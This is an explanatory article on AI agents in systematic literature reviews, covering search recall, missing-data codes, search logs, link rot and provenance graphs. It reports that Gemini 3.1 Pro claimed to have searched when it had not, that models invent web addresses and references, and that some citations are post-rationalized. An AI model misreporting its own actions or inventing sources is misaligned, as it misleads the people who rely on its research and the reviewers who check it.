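| Hard case | If chance decided between whole clinics, use "randomised trial" and add a note |
| Evidence | Copy the sentence that describes how people or clinics received reminders |

The manager should fix these rules before seeing the results, to avoid adjusting a definition until the answers look right. Macnamara warns that someone who keeps rewriting prompts in response to a model's output may be training it to agree with them, in which case it would no longer be an independent second coder. A trial run on a few papers is still useful because it reveals overlapping categories. Zabaleta and Lin drafted their definitions from 50 papers, revised them using a model's suggestions, and then applied the final version to all 888. Any later change should be dated, and the agent should redo the earlier labels under the new rule.

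*Patient-Specific Implant Design*, a systematic review in which AI systems did the screening and extraction, followed much of this advice. Its authors fixed the protocol before the search, dated every deviation from it and gave the AI written instructions for extraction. A second AI system repeated the work on a random sample. The first system's output matched an adjudicated version of that sample for 85% to 100% of records, depending on the field. The authors caution that these figures measure agreement between machine readings of the same text.

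Breaking a screening decision into separate criteria makes it easier to check, because the agent has to record which criterion a study failed. Huotala and colleagues found that calculating the overall decision from the answers for each criterion reduced screening performance only slightly. But one wrong answer can exclude a relevant study. If a study has to meet five criteria and the agent judges each correctly 97% of the time, independently, only about 86% of relevant studies will pass all five.

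#### A supporting passage for every label

For each label and figure, the agent should quote the exact words that support it and give their location in the document. For a number, the quote needs to include what the number measures, for which group and over what period, because "8%" alone would not reveal the mistake in the reminder example. If the number comes from a table, the agent should copy the row label and column heading. A program can check that the passage appears in the source, so a person only has to judge whether it justifies the label.

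The passages can also improve the agent's later work. Zabaleta and Lin gave models example screening decisions on full papers, some with a quotation and a one-sentence reason from the researchers. Adding these reasons raised the average screening score by 15%.

#### Three kinds of missing answer

An empty cell can mean several things, and the codebook should give each its own code.

| Code | When the agent uses it | What the reader can conclude |
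|---|---|---|
| Not reported | It read the whole document and any supplements, and they do not give the answer | The study is silent on this point |
| Not found | It looked but read only part of the document, or could not interpret what it read | Nothing until someone looks again |
| Not accessible | The document, or the part likely to hold the answer, would not open | Nothing until someone obtains it |

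None of these means "no", because a "no" has to come from the study itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that the manager asks whether reminders saved staff time in 40 studies. Ten report a saving, ten report no saving, twelve do not report whether there was one, the agent finds no answer in five, and three will not open. An agent that enters "no" in every blank would report that 25% of studies found a saving. Among the 20 studies with an answer, the share is 50%. If all eight unresolved studies turned out to have an answer, the share among those 28 studies could be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

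#### What the agent read

The table should also record whether the agent read the title, the abstract, the full text or the full text with its supplements. Some criteria can't be judged from an abstract, as Huotala and colleagues point out, and many records don't have one. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* had 1,484 records, 602 of them without an abstract, and gave those 602 a separate code and route so that the models did not have to guess from the title.

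Even the label "full text" can overstate how much of a study's material an agent has read, because the agent may read only the main PDF. A careful human coder also checks supplements, data repositories and earlier versions of the study. Macnamara warns that this gap can leave researchers with the false impression that they have considered everything known about the study. A system that cuts off long pages, as MS-Agent does, should label those pages "partial text" and record "not found" for any answer missing from the text it read.

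## What did the search miss, and how should its limits be recorded?

A reviewer can check every label and figure in an evidence table against the documents the search returned, but nothing in the table shows which studies the search missed. To measure how much an AI tool misses, researchers usually give it a question that a systematic review has already answered and count how many of the review's studies it finds.

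### How much of the known evidence AI searches find

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested Elicit against four reviews, two of which Golder had worked on. Elicit is a commercial research assistant that searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 126 million papers. It selects the 500 papers it ranks as most relevant and screens them against criteria that the user can edit. In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder gave Elicit each review's question. They counted a study as relevant if the original review had included it, or if Elicit found it and it met the review's criteria.

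| Review | Known relevant studies | Found by the original search | Found by Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 56 (97%) | 16 (28%) |
| Physical activity programmes | 51 | 50 (98%) | 13 (25%) |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 48 (92%) | 36 (69%) |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 41 (91%) | 16 (36%) |

Elicit's average sensitivity was 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Its average precision was 41.8%, compared with 7.6%, but this comparison is unfair to the original searches because Elicit's results had already been screened and theirs had not. Elicit also found 11 qualifying studies that the original teams had missed. Four of these were fertility trials not indexed in MEDLINE or Embase, the two main medical databases.

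Newer chatbots do better, though they still miss many studies. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues put questions from 20 newly published Cochrane reviews to three chatbots with web search (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, 2026). On average, a single answer contained 39.2% of the studies in the matching review. GPT-5.5 averaged 63.1%, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 37.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 17.3%. Much of the difference came from how many studies each chatbot listed. GPT-5.5 named about 16 per answer and Gemini about four, while the reviews included 22 on average. These scores may be slightly too high, because the chatbots could have taken studies from existing reviews. The researchers told them not to, but 66 of Claude's 240 answers mentioned a Cochrane review.

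Those were ordinary chat modes. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* tested a deep research agent on dental implants. The agent found 11 of the 23 relevant articles in 19 minutes, while two people searching by hand took 13 and 15 hours. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven deep research agents to find the 19 papers behind one table in a 2006 review of how calcium binds to a heart protein. Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8 did best, finding 53.7% of them on average, while OpenAI's with GPT-5.5 found 38.9%.

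Most of these results are well above the median recall of 17% reported by Adam (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*, though Gemini's 17.3% is about level with it. The review summarises 18 studies of 22 search tools, with recall ranging from 0% to 97%. It last searched for studies in October 2025, so it covers mostly older tools. The newer figures suggest progress, but the questions differ too much between studies to tell how much.

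Some benchmarks give lower scores because they compare what agents find with the reference lists of ordinary papers. On *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited, and newer agents reached at most 25.1% in a second test. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) excluded references that an author could have left out or replaced, and OpenAI's deep research agent still found only 18.7% of the rest. These figures are weaker evidence of missed studies than the comparisons with systematic reviews, because authors cite papers for many reasons. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), an LLM judge rated only 51% of human authors' citations as at least moderately relevant to the citing paper's topic.

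### Why relevant studies go missing

Lau and Golder found that Elicit missed 125 studies that the original reviews had included. Most were lost through the query and the ranking, since 76 were in Semantic Scholar but did not reach Elicit's top 500. Another 34 reached the top 500 but failed Elicit's screening, and 15 were not in Semantic Scholar at all.

Search tools rank records by their resemblance to the query, so a trial about "SMS prompts" and "non-attendance" may rank low when the hospital manager asks about text reminders and missed appointments. The form of the query can matter even more than its words. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* reports that Elicit found 15 of 30 known studies on glaucoma and hearing loss, but found none when the researchers entered a Boolean query, which joins search words with AND and OR as librarians do in databases.

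Language models also have trouble writing queries for ordinary databases. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested searches that a model had written for 81 completed reviews. Average recall was 62%, but 35 searches found every target article and 18 found none. After improvements, 62 found every target article and three found none. A detail about the user can also change the results. When Liu and colleagues varied only the opening of each request, average recall was 36.1% if the user claimed to be a patient and 42.8% if the user claimed to be a researcher.

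Ranking favours larger studies. The studies that at least one chatbot found had a median of 195 participants, compared with 97 for those that none found. After Liu and colleagues adjusted for age, citations and open access, each doubling of a study's size raised its odds of appearing by 50%. Small studies count for less in a combined average, so missing them may change the answer less than the recall figure suggests. But if the only trial in a rural clinic is small, the manager could easily miss the evidence most relevant to that clinic.

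No index is complete, and new work takes time to appear in one. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, collected 348 studies. Of these, 259 came from two rounds of searching arXiv, 65 from the commercial index Scopus, and 24 from four other sources. Searching only arXiv would have missed about a quarter of the studies.

Paywalls seem to limit what an agent can read more than what it can find. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) observes that AI-generated reviews rely exclusively on papers accessible online. Yet two-thirds of the 76 indexed studies that Elicit missed were free to read, and Liu and colleagues found no clear link between open access and a study's chance of appearing. Abstracts are usually free, so a tool can often find a paper even when it can't read or extract data from the full text. A site that blocks automated visitors can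 cause a more serious loss, because its pages may never enter the tool's index.

Language also limits the search. An English query will rarely match a Spanish report unless the record includes an English title or abstract.

Date limits can let in ineligible studies and exclude eligible ones. Lau and Golder told Elicit to accept only physical activity studies published since 2015, but nine of the 30 it accepted were older. It also rejected three eligible studies partly because it could not confirm when they were published.

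Finally, an agent may stop before it has found everything because it judges the evidence sufficient or reaches a limit on time, tokens or page visits. *Writing literature reviews with AI* points out that users can't tell whether a model considered 100 results or thousands. Providers set some of these limits. Romanov and colleagues abandoned one platform after it reduced the computing power for free accounts, and they could not test Opus 5 because it used up their allowance immediately. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to look up background material, it repeatedly failed to search at all and typically claimed that it had.

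### Asking the same question again

An agent can find different studies each time it receives the same request. Liu and colleagues put every request to each chatbot four times, in new sessions. They compared the lists of correctly found studies using Jaccard overlap, which is 1 when two lists are identical. The average overlap was 0.80 for GPT-5.5, 0.61 for Claude and 0.56 for Gemini. For two lists of equal length, these scores mean that 89%, 76% and 72% of the studies in one list also appear in the other.

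Deep research agents can vary much more. Romanov and colleagues gave each agent the same prompt five times. Opus 4.8 found between 37% and 74% of the 19 papers, and Gemini found between 5% and 37%. A user who ran Opus 4.8 once could have received twice as many of the papers as another user who asked the same question.

Repeating a search helps, but it can still miss many studies. In the study by Liu and colleagues, each chatbot answered every question 12 times, four times for each type of user. Claude's combined answers included 53.4% of the 442 studies in the reviews, GPT-5.5's included 68.6% and Gemini's included 26.9%. 114 of the studies did not appear in any of the 720 answers.

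### Academic databases and the open web

Academic search tools and general agents tend to miss different material. The librarian Tay explains in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* that tools such as Undermind, Elicit and Consensus mostly search an index of scholarly papers, while general agents browse the live web. An index is more stable, and the tool can check that a paper it cites is there. But Semantic Scholar, which several of these tools use, has gaps in its coverage of books, and a web search is better for recent policies. The manager would probably find a published trial in an academic index, but a hospital's own evaluation might only be on its website.

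Around August 2025, Tay preferred academic tools for scholarly work, partly because general agents often invented references. In the 2026 test by Romanov and colleagues, however, the specialist literature agent Edison found 29.5% of the papers, fewer than Anthropic's and OpenAI's general agents, and none of the three invented references. Edison may have depended more on free papers, since 91% of those it cited were open access, compared with 63% across all the agents. The test covered only one question, about old and specialised papers, so it doesn't settle which type of tool is better.

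*DeepER-Med* (2026) reports that its medical research agent retrieved more studies per question than OpenAI's deep research agent, and that 45% of them were from the past five years, compared with 34% for OpenAI's. Google's AI search returned an even larger share of recent studies, but more of its references were untraceable. These figures measure how many references each system returned and how recent they were, but not how many relevant studies it missed.

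The "open web" also differs from one agent to another. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users. Reddit and YouTube were among the sites that ChatGPT's and Grok's search tools returned most often, but they were absent from Claude's results. A user could not tell this from an answer.

Users see very few of the pages that these searches return.

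| Platform | Pages returned per query | Pages returned per request | Share of returned pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.1 | 43.2 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 9.2 | 16.6 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 9.0 | 40.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 5.5 | 14.4 | 34.1% |

These shares depend heavily on the set-up. When Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 prompts directly to the models, Grok cited 25.5% of the returned pages and Claude cited 39.7%. The conversations were ordinary chats, so the figures for long research reports may differ.

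An agent may have used a page that it didn't cite. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims matched a page that the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. A list of links can't show whether the agent ignored the uncited pages, found them irrelevant or used them without credit, so that information has to come from a search log.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

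Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a later catch. Reviewers can apply the same method, called capture-recapture, to two searches. Suppose search A finds 60 relevant studies, search B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. These numbers are invented. Search A found 30 of B's 50 studies, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the relevant studies, then its 60 studies are 60% of the total:

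estimated total = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The two searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different studies, so they missed an estimated 20. Allowing only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 84 to 115, so between about four and 35 studies could be missing.

The estimate assumes that both searches define relevance the same way and that they are independent, meaning a study on A's list is no more likely than any other relevant study to be on B's.

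The method can correct an overestimate of a search's sensitivity. Lau and Golder calculated sensitivity as if Elicit and the original searches had together found every relevant study. Applying the formula to each of their four reviews gives a total of about 227 relevant studies, compared with the 206 they knew of. On that estimate, the original searches found 86% of the relevant studies rather than 95%.

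Two agents that search the same index will both miss any study it doesn't contain. Suppose, in another invented case, that 100 relevant studies exist and the index holds 80 of them. One agent finds 48 and the other finds 40, and their choices within the index are independent, so 24 studies are on both lists. The formula gives 48 × 40 / 24 = 80, which is the number of relevant studies in the index but leaves out the 20 outside it. If both agents also favour large trials, their lists will overlap more. With 32 studies in common, the estimate falls to 60.

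The chatbot results from Liu and colleagues show how large this error can be. Of the 442 studies included in the Cochrane reviews, GPT-5.5 found 303, Claude found 236, and both found 212. Together they found 327 different studies. The formula gives a total of 337, so a reviewer would conclude that only ten were missing, when 115 were. The chatbots come from different companies, but their searches were not independent. Some of the error comes from combining 20 questions, because both chatbots found more on easy questions than on hard ones.

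Adding more search tools doesn't necessarily help, because they may all miss the same studies. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* compared PubMed and four AI tools on four cardiology topics. Human reviewers had used 59 studies on these topics, and 26 of them did not appear in any of the five tools' results. This may be partly because each query returned only about ten articles.

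The estimate can also be too high. If one search covers mainly English journals and the other mainly Spanish ones, their lists will barely overlap, and the formula will produce a very large estimate of unseen studies. The most useful pair of searches would use different indexes and methods, but each would have a fair chance of finding any relevant study. For example, the manager could compare the agent's list with a librarian's database search. If the two searches are likely to miss the same studies, the manager should treat the estimate as a minimum.

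### What a search report should contain

PRISMA is a widely used set of guidelines for reporting systematic reviews. PRISMA-S, which Rethlefsen and colleagues published in 2021, extends it with a 16-item checklist for literature searches. Reports that follow the checklist should give enough detail for another person to repeat the search. An agent's log should include more information, because the agent writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and may act differently next time.

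| PRISMA-S asks for | An agent's log should add |
|---|---|
| Every database and its platform, as well as any registries, websites, citation searches and personal contacts | The search tool, its version and the index behind it |
| The full strategy for each database, exactly as the searcher ran it, with any limits, filters and earlier strategies reused | The user's request, the agent's instructions and every query it sent, in order |
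| The date of each search and the method for any updates | The model, its version, its settings and the type of account |
| Any peer review of the strategy | Whether a person approved the queries, and when |
| The number of records from each source and the method for removing duplicates | The results opened and rejected, with reasons, each failed page and the reason for stopping |

Current products often do not show some of this. Lau and Golder found that Elicit shows its screening criteria and scores but not the query it sends to Semantic Scholar, so nobody can repeat its search. Romanov and colleagues could not tell which model some deep research modes were running. Liu and colleagues did not have full search histories for the chatbots they studied, so they could not rule out that an answer had drawn on a Cochrane review without mentioning it. Tay notes that some academic tools now show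 how many searches they ran and what each one added, though not in enough detail for a systematic review.

The software should record each search and page visit automatically, because Gemini's false claims show that a model's own account may be wrong. The agent still has to give its reasons for rejecting results, which a person can check against the saved records.

Here is a log for the manager's question. The products, searches and numbers are all invented.

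| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and limits | Do text-message reminders reduce missed outpatient appointments? Studies published since 1 January 2020, in any language |
| Model and budget | Model A, version 4.1, paid account, with a limit of 35 page visits |
| Search 1 | 12 May 2026, 09:02 UTC. MedBase, last updated 11 May. Query: ("text message" OR SMS) AND ("missed appointment" OR "no-show"). 140 results, all screened |
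| Search 2 | 09:10 UTC. WebFind, version 2.3. Query: text reminders missed outpatient appointments study. First 10 results screened, total unknown |
| Search 3 | 09:14 UTC. WebFind, version 2.3. Query: recordatorios SMS citas médicas ausencias. First 10 results screened, total unknown |
| Duplicates | 12 removed, leaving 148 results |
| Rejected without opening | 113, each with a saved reason |
| Failed to open | 4. Three were behind paywalls, and one site blocked automated visitors. Two of the abstracts describe randomised trials but do not give the setting |
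| Read and rejected | 19. Eleven did not cover outpatients, and eight had no comparison group |
| Kept | 12 |
| Planned but not searched | A register of clinical trials |
| Reason for stopping | The agent reached its limit of 35 page visits |

The manager can act on this log without repeating the research. A librarian could obtain the two trials behind paywalls, and the agent could search the trial register with a new budget. The log also shows that search 1 left out "reminder", "non-attendance" and other terms that authors may have used.

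A random check of rejected results can find screening errors, but a clean result needs careful wording. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* reports that a recheck of 50 unselected records found no further eligible studies, but that this does not prove perfect recall. Finding none in 50 is still compatible with about 6% of a large set of unselected records being eligible. The review is also cautious about another check, in which its search found 145 of 146 studies already known to be eligible. A high score was expected because the reviewers had used known missed studies to choose the search terms.

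### "We found none", "none exists" and "we could not look"

Writers often report the absence of evidence in words that claim more than the search can support.

| Statement | When a writer can use it |
|---|---|
| We found none | The search ran as planned, and nothing it returned met the criteria |
| None exists | A complete list exists, and someone has checked all of it |
| We could not look | A search did not run, or the relevant pages did not open |

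A search can occasionally justify the claim "none exists". If a law requires every approved device to appear in a public register, a full check of that register can show that a device has no approval. Research literature has no such register, so a search that finds nothing usually supports only the claim "we found none".

An empty result is stronger evidence that no relevant studies exist when the search has high recall. Suppose three relevant studies exist and the search has an independent 39% chance of finding each one, close to the average for a single chatbot answer in the study by Liu and colleagues. The chance of finding none is 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61, or about 23%. With 95% recall, it would be about one in 8,000. If the studies share a feature that makes them hard to find, such as an unusual term, the search is more likely to miss all three. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic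 Review Search Strategies*, 18 of the 81 original searches found none of the target articles, although people had already found studies for every review.

Suppose the agent's report tells the manager:

"No randomised trial has tested text reminders in rural clinics."

The log supports a much narrower statement:

"We found no randomised trial of text reminders in rural outpatient clinics published since 2020. On 12 May 2026, the agent searched MedBase in English and the open web in English and Spanish. It could not open the full text of two randomised trials whose abstracts do not give the setting, and it did not search any trial register."

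If the summary has room for only one sentence, the manager could write, "Our search found no rural trial, but we have not yet read two possible ones."

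## What record keeps a claim tied to its source?

A search log shows where an agent looked, but a reviewer checking a sentence needs the exact text it was based on. Most reports give only a web address. The page may have disappeared since the agent read it, or the agent may have made the address up.

### Dead links and invented links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used a program to tell dead links from invented addresses. It requested each address and counted the link as failing if the site did not answer or returned any error other than 403, which usually means that a site is refusing automated visitors. The program then looked up each failing link in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. The researchers classed the link as dead if the archive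 held a copy from any date, because the page had once existed, and as invented if it held no copy.

They applied this test to 23,269 addresses in the output of ten systems, all from 2025 or earlier, on *DeepResearch Bench*. Depending on the system, 3.0% to 13.3% of the addresses were invented, and 5.4% to 18.5% failed overall. Five of the systems show the range.

| System | Addresses | Failing | Dead | Invented |
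|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's deep research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with ordinary search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, so the 10.7% reflects that product more than research agents in general. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the average for models with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect either company's system.

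The test cannot distinguish an invented page from a real one that disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it, so gaps in the archive raise the invented rate. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this but still call their figures conservative lower bounds, partly because they did not count 403 errors as failures. That choice can hide very few invented addresses, because when they opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites. They did count failed connections as failures, and about half of those in the browser test also came from working sites. The published rates are therefore better treated as estimates that could be too high.

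A rough calculation shows how much the gaps could matter. Suppose the archive holds a share a of the real pages that have disappeared, and d is the measured rate of dead links. The true rate is then d/a, so the test wrongly classes a share d/a − d of addresses as invented. If a is two-thirds, this error is 3.3 percentage points for OpenAI's agent, and only 0.2% of its addresses would be invented. The invented rate for Google's agent would still be 10.7%. Google's agent therefore almost certainly made up many addresses, but OpenAI's may have made up hardly any.

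#### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a tool called urlhealth. They gave it to three models, which could use it to check and replace links while answering 435 questions from specialists. The tool labels a link as invented only if the site returns a 404 error (page not found) and the archive has no copy. It leaves most other errors unclassified.

| Model | Failing links before | Failing links after, according to the text | Dead and invented links after, according to the detailed results | Unclassified after |
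|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The paper reports that fewer than 1% of links still failed for each of the three models, but its detailed results give 2.4% for GPT-5.1. In the browser test, 11% of unclassified links were dead, and at that rate they would add one or two percentage points to each model's total.

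Part of the improvement may also come from counting a different set of links. In the main test on these questions, Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the search tools' results, which can include pages that the answer never cites. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 addresses per question in that test and 11 when it had the link checker.

GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had flagged. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented addresses remained, and 7.5% of the model's final links failed.

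Most citations that fail to support their claims link to pages that open normally, so even a perfect link checker would miss them. A model that has to remove failing links might replace a dead link to the right study with a working link to a page that only mentions the study. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement pages supported the answers.

### Pages that disappear and pages that change

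Link rot is the gradual loss of pages that once worked. The Internet Archive cites a 2024 Pew Research Center study in which 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. The Archive's own analysis suggests that the Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15% of the pages Pew found missing. The pages OpenAI's agent cites must be better preserved than that, because the archive held copies of about 65% of the pages behind the agent's failing links.

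Content drift is harder to notice because the address still works, so a link checker reports no problem even though the text has changed since the agent read it. The digital rights group EFF (2026) points out that news sites edit, change or remove articles, sometimes without saying so, and that an archived copy is often the only record of the original. Suppose the hospital's web page said 38% when the agent read it, and the hospital later corrected this to 31%. A reviewer who opened the link after the correction would conclude that the agent had copied the number wrongly. Drift can also hide a real mistake if the page changes to match what the agent wrote.

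Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Zittrain, Albert and Lessig found that over 70% of the links in the *Harvard Law Review*, and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions, no longer led to the cited content.

A person or an agent can guard against these losses in several ways, each of which establishes something different.

| What to record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
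|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | Which work the citation means, even if the page moves | Whether the agent read the work, and in which version |
| Dated archive copy | What the archive received from that address on that date | Whether the agent saw the same text |
| Version number | Which edition the publisher says this is | Whether the publisher changed the text without changing the number |
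| File hash | That a saved file is identical to the one the agent saved | Whether the file was genuine or accurate in the first place |
| Exact passage | Which words should support the claim | Whether the rest of the document changes their meaning |

The best-known persistent identifier is the DOI (digital object identifier), which publishers register for articles and data sets. When an article moves, the publisher updates the register so that the DOI still leads to it. But a language model can attach an identifier to the wrong work. Rao and colleagues describe an early test by Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), in which all five references ChatGPT gave on a medical topic had made-up titles and PubMed numbers that led to unrelated papers.

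The nearest archive copy may be months older or newer than the page the agent read, so its date matters. The agent can avoid this gap by requesting a copy when it opens the page. Perma.cc, a service that Zittrain and colleagues proposed for legal citations, preserves pages for this purpose.

A file hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the contents of a file. If someone changes even one character of the file, the program will almost certainly produce a different string. Two copies of the same article can also have different hashes, because some publishers stamp the download date on every PDF. Checking a hash requires a saved copy of the file. If the agent could rewrite both the file and its hash, a match would not show that the file is unchanged, so somebody else should hold one of them.

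The exact passage is the most useful item for judging whether a source supports a claim, and it helps when a reviewer can't open the source. Rao and colleagues cite *MisCiteBench*, a test by Li and colleagues (2026) with 6,350 wrong citations that experts confirmed. An automated checker was almost perfect when it could read the cited paper, but its accuracy fell to between 66% and 80% when the paper was behind a paywall.

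A matching passage does not show that the agent got the claim from it. According to a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues, up to 57% of citations from systems that retrieve documents were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model wrote the sentence from what it learned in training and then found a document that seemed to match. Such a citation can still be good evidence for the manager, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to know where an error came from, or for a reviewer who assumes that the agent formed its view by reading the sources.

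### When publishers block the archive

The Internet Archive, the best-known public archive, is losing access to some news sites. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) reports that 241 news sites disallowed at least one of the Archive's crawlers in January and 382 did in May, 342 of them local outlets. Many publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Wayback Machine to train models, although none could confirm to Nieman Lab that this had happened.

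Nieman Lab counted instructions in robots.txt, a file in which a site asks crawlers not to visit certain pages. This count is a poor measure of what the archive is missing, because some sites name a crawler that the Wayback Machine says it does not use, and others may block the archive without mentioning it in the file. Part of the increase since January is also due to Nieman Lab adding crawler names and checking more sites by hand.

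Some restrictions go further than a request. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that *The New York Times* confirmed it was "hard blocking" the Internet Archive's crawlers. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that *The Guardian* lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages and the interface that programs use to search the archive. A link checker that relies on this interface could classify a real *Guardian* article as invented if its address stopped working.

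*The Baltimore Banner*, for example, blocks the Internet Archive but allows the crawlers of major AI companies, including those for ChatGPT and Claude. An agent could therefore read and cite one of its stories, and if the link later died, a reviewer might have no archived copy to check.

The archive's defences against heavy automated traffic are another source of error. In *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026), the Internet Archive apologises for sometimes blocking real people with error 429 ("too many requests"). A refused look-up doesn't show whether a copy exists, so a careful checker would record "could not look" and try again, as with a search that failed to run.

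The safest course is to save a private copy when the agent reads the page. Copyright may prevent the manager from publishing the whole copy, but the record can still include a short passage, the access date and the file hash. A reviewer permitted to see the saved file can then confirm that it matches the record.

### What a record of actions contains

PROV is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing where data came from. It uses three kinds of object. An entity is a thing such as a file or a paragraph, an activity uses or produces entities, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. Links between them record, for example, that an activity used one file and produced another.

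For the manager's question, PROV could represent the hospital's paper, the researcher agent's note and the final report as entities. The researcher agent would be responsible for the summarising activity, which used the paper and produced the note, and the orchestrator for the writing activity, which used the note and produced the report.

This record would look the same whether the note was right or wrong. If the researcher agent called the before-and-after comparison a randomised trial, the record would still show that the note came from the paper and the report from the note. Rasheed and colleagues argue that PROV helps people reproduce a workflow but does not show why a claim is correct or which evidence supports it.

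The standard PROV vocabulary lacks links for support and contradiction, but developers can treat each claim as an entity and add these links themselves. Rasheed and colleagues call PROV a foundation for such a record, and they mention PROV-AGENT (Souza and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the standard to the interactions of AI agents.

### A graph from claims back to evidence

Rasheed and colleagues propose a provenance graph for each question a user asks. A graph here is a set of linked points called nodes, and theirs has three types of node.

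| Node | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source | An identifier, a DOI or web address, an excerpt and the time |
| Reasoning step | An identifier, the inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it |
| Claim | An identifier, the statement and its location in the report |

Each link records that one node supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it. A "supports" link also has a strength v, from 0 to 1, which measures how fully one node establishes the other. To check a claim, a reviewer starts at its node and follows the links backward. The sources and reasoning steps along the way make up the claim's provenance path, π(c).

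The graph provides the data for four measures, which Rasheed and colleagues call the Auditable Autonomous Research standard. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path to their sources. If C is the set of claims, then

PCov = |{c ∈ C : π(c) is complete}| / |C|

Provenance soundness is the share of citations that support their claims. If P is the set of pairs in which claim c cites source s, and τ is the minimum strength that counts as support, then

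PSnd = |{(c, s) ∈ P : v(c, s) > τ}| / |P|

Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports. If K is the set of all such conflicts and D is the set it reports, then

CTran = |D| / |K|

Audit effort is the average time that an expert needs to verify a claim with the graph and the sources at hand. If experts check n claims and spend T₁ to Tₙ minutes on them, then

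AEff = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) / n

#### The four measures on a small report

Suppose the manager's report makes five claims. The claims and all the numbers are invented.

| Claim | Cited source | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missed appointments at one hospital fell from 13% to 8% after text reminders began | Hospital's paper | 0.95 |
| 2. Text reminders cut missed appointments by 38% | Hospital's paper | 0.40 |
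| 2. The same claim | *Northfield Health Review* | 0.90 |
| 3. Reminders reduced missed appointments in randomised trials | University's systematic review | 0.92 |
| 4. Reminders work equally well in rural clinics | University's systematic review | 0.20 |
| 5. Reminders save staff time | None | None |

Claims 1 to 4 each have a path back to a source, so coverage is 4/5, or 80%. With a threshold of 0.5, three of the five citations support their claims, so soundness is 60%. Raising the threshold to 0.91 would lower soundness to 40% without any change to the report, so scores with different thresholds are hard to compare.

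Suppose the sources conflict on two points. The *Review* and the hospital's paper contradict each other on the study's design, and a reminder company says that reminders save staff time, while the systematic review found no saving. If the report mentions only the conflict over design, its contradiction transparency is 1/2, or 50%. If an expert takes three, nine and six minutes to check claims 1, 2 and 4, the audit effort is the average, six minutes per claim.

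The paper explains its example's soundness score of 0.25 in two inconsistent ways. A caption describes it as one valid citation out of four, matching the formula, which counts citations. The main text describes it as one traceable claim out of four, but the example has only three claims.

#### What the scores can hide

In the manager's report, claim 2 gets credit because it matches what the *Review* says, even though the *Review* misdescribes the study behind it. The graph has no obvious place to record that error, because Rasheed and colleagues do not allow links that lead into a source. So the graph can't show that the *Review* took its figure from the hospital's paper, or that two sources use the same data. Adding the origin code from the labelling scheme to each source node would fix this.

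The strength scores can also be wrong. In the paper's example, a language model assigns them by estimating whether one text follows from another, so it can make the same errors as any LLM judge. If the agent writes its own reasoning steps, the graph may contain a tidy explanation that the agent produced after it had already chosen the sentence.

To measure contradiction transparency, somebody has to know all the conflicts between sources, including those the system missed. People would have to read a sample of the sources and look for conflicts. Otherwise, a system that detected one conflict and missed ten could appear to score 100%.

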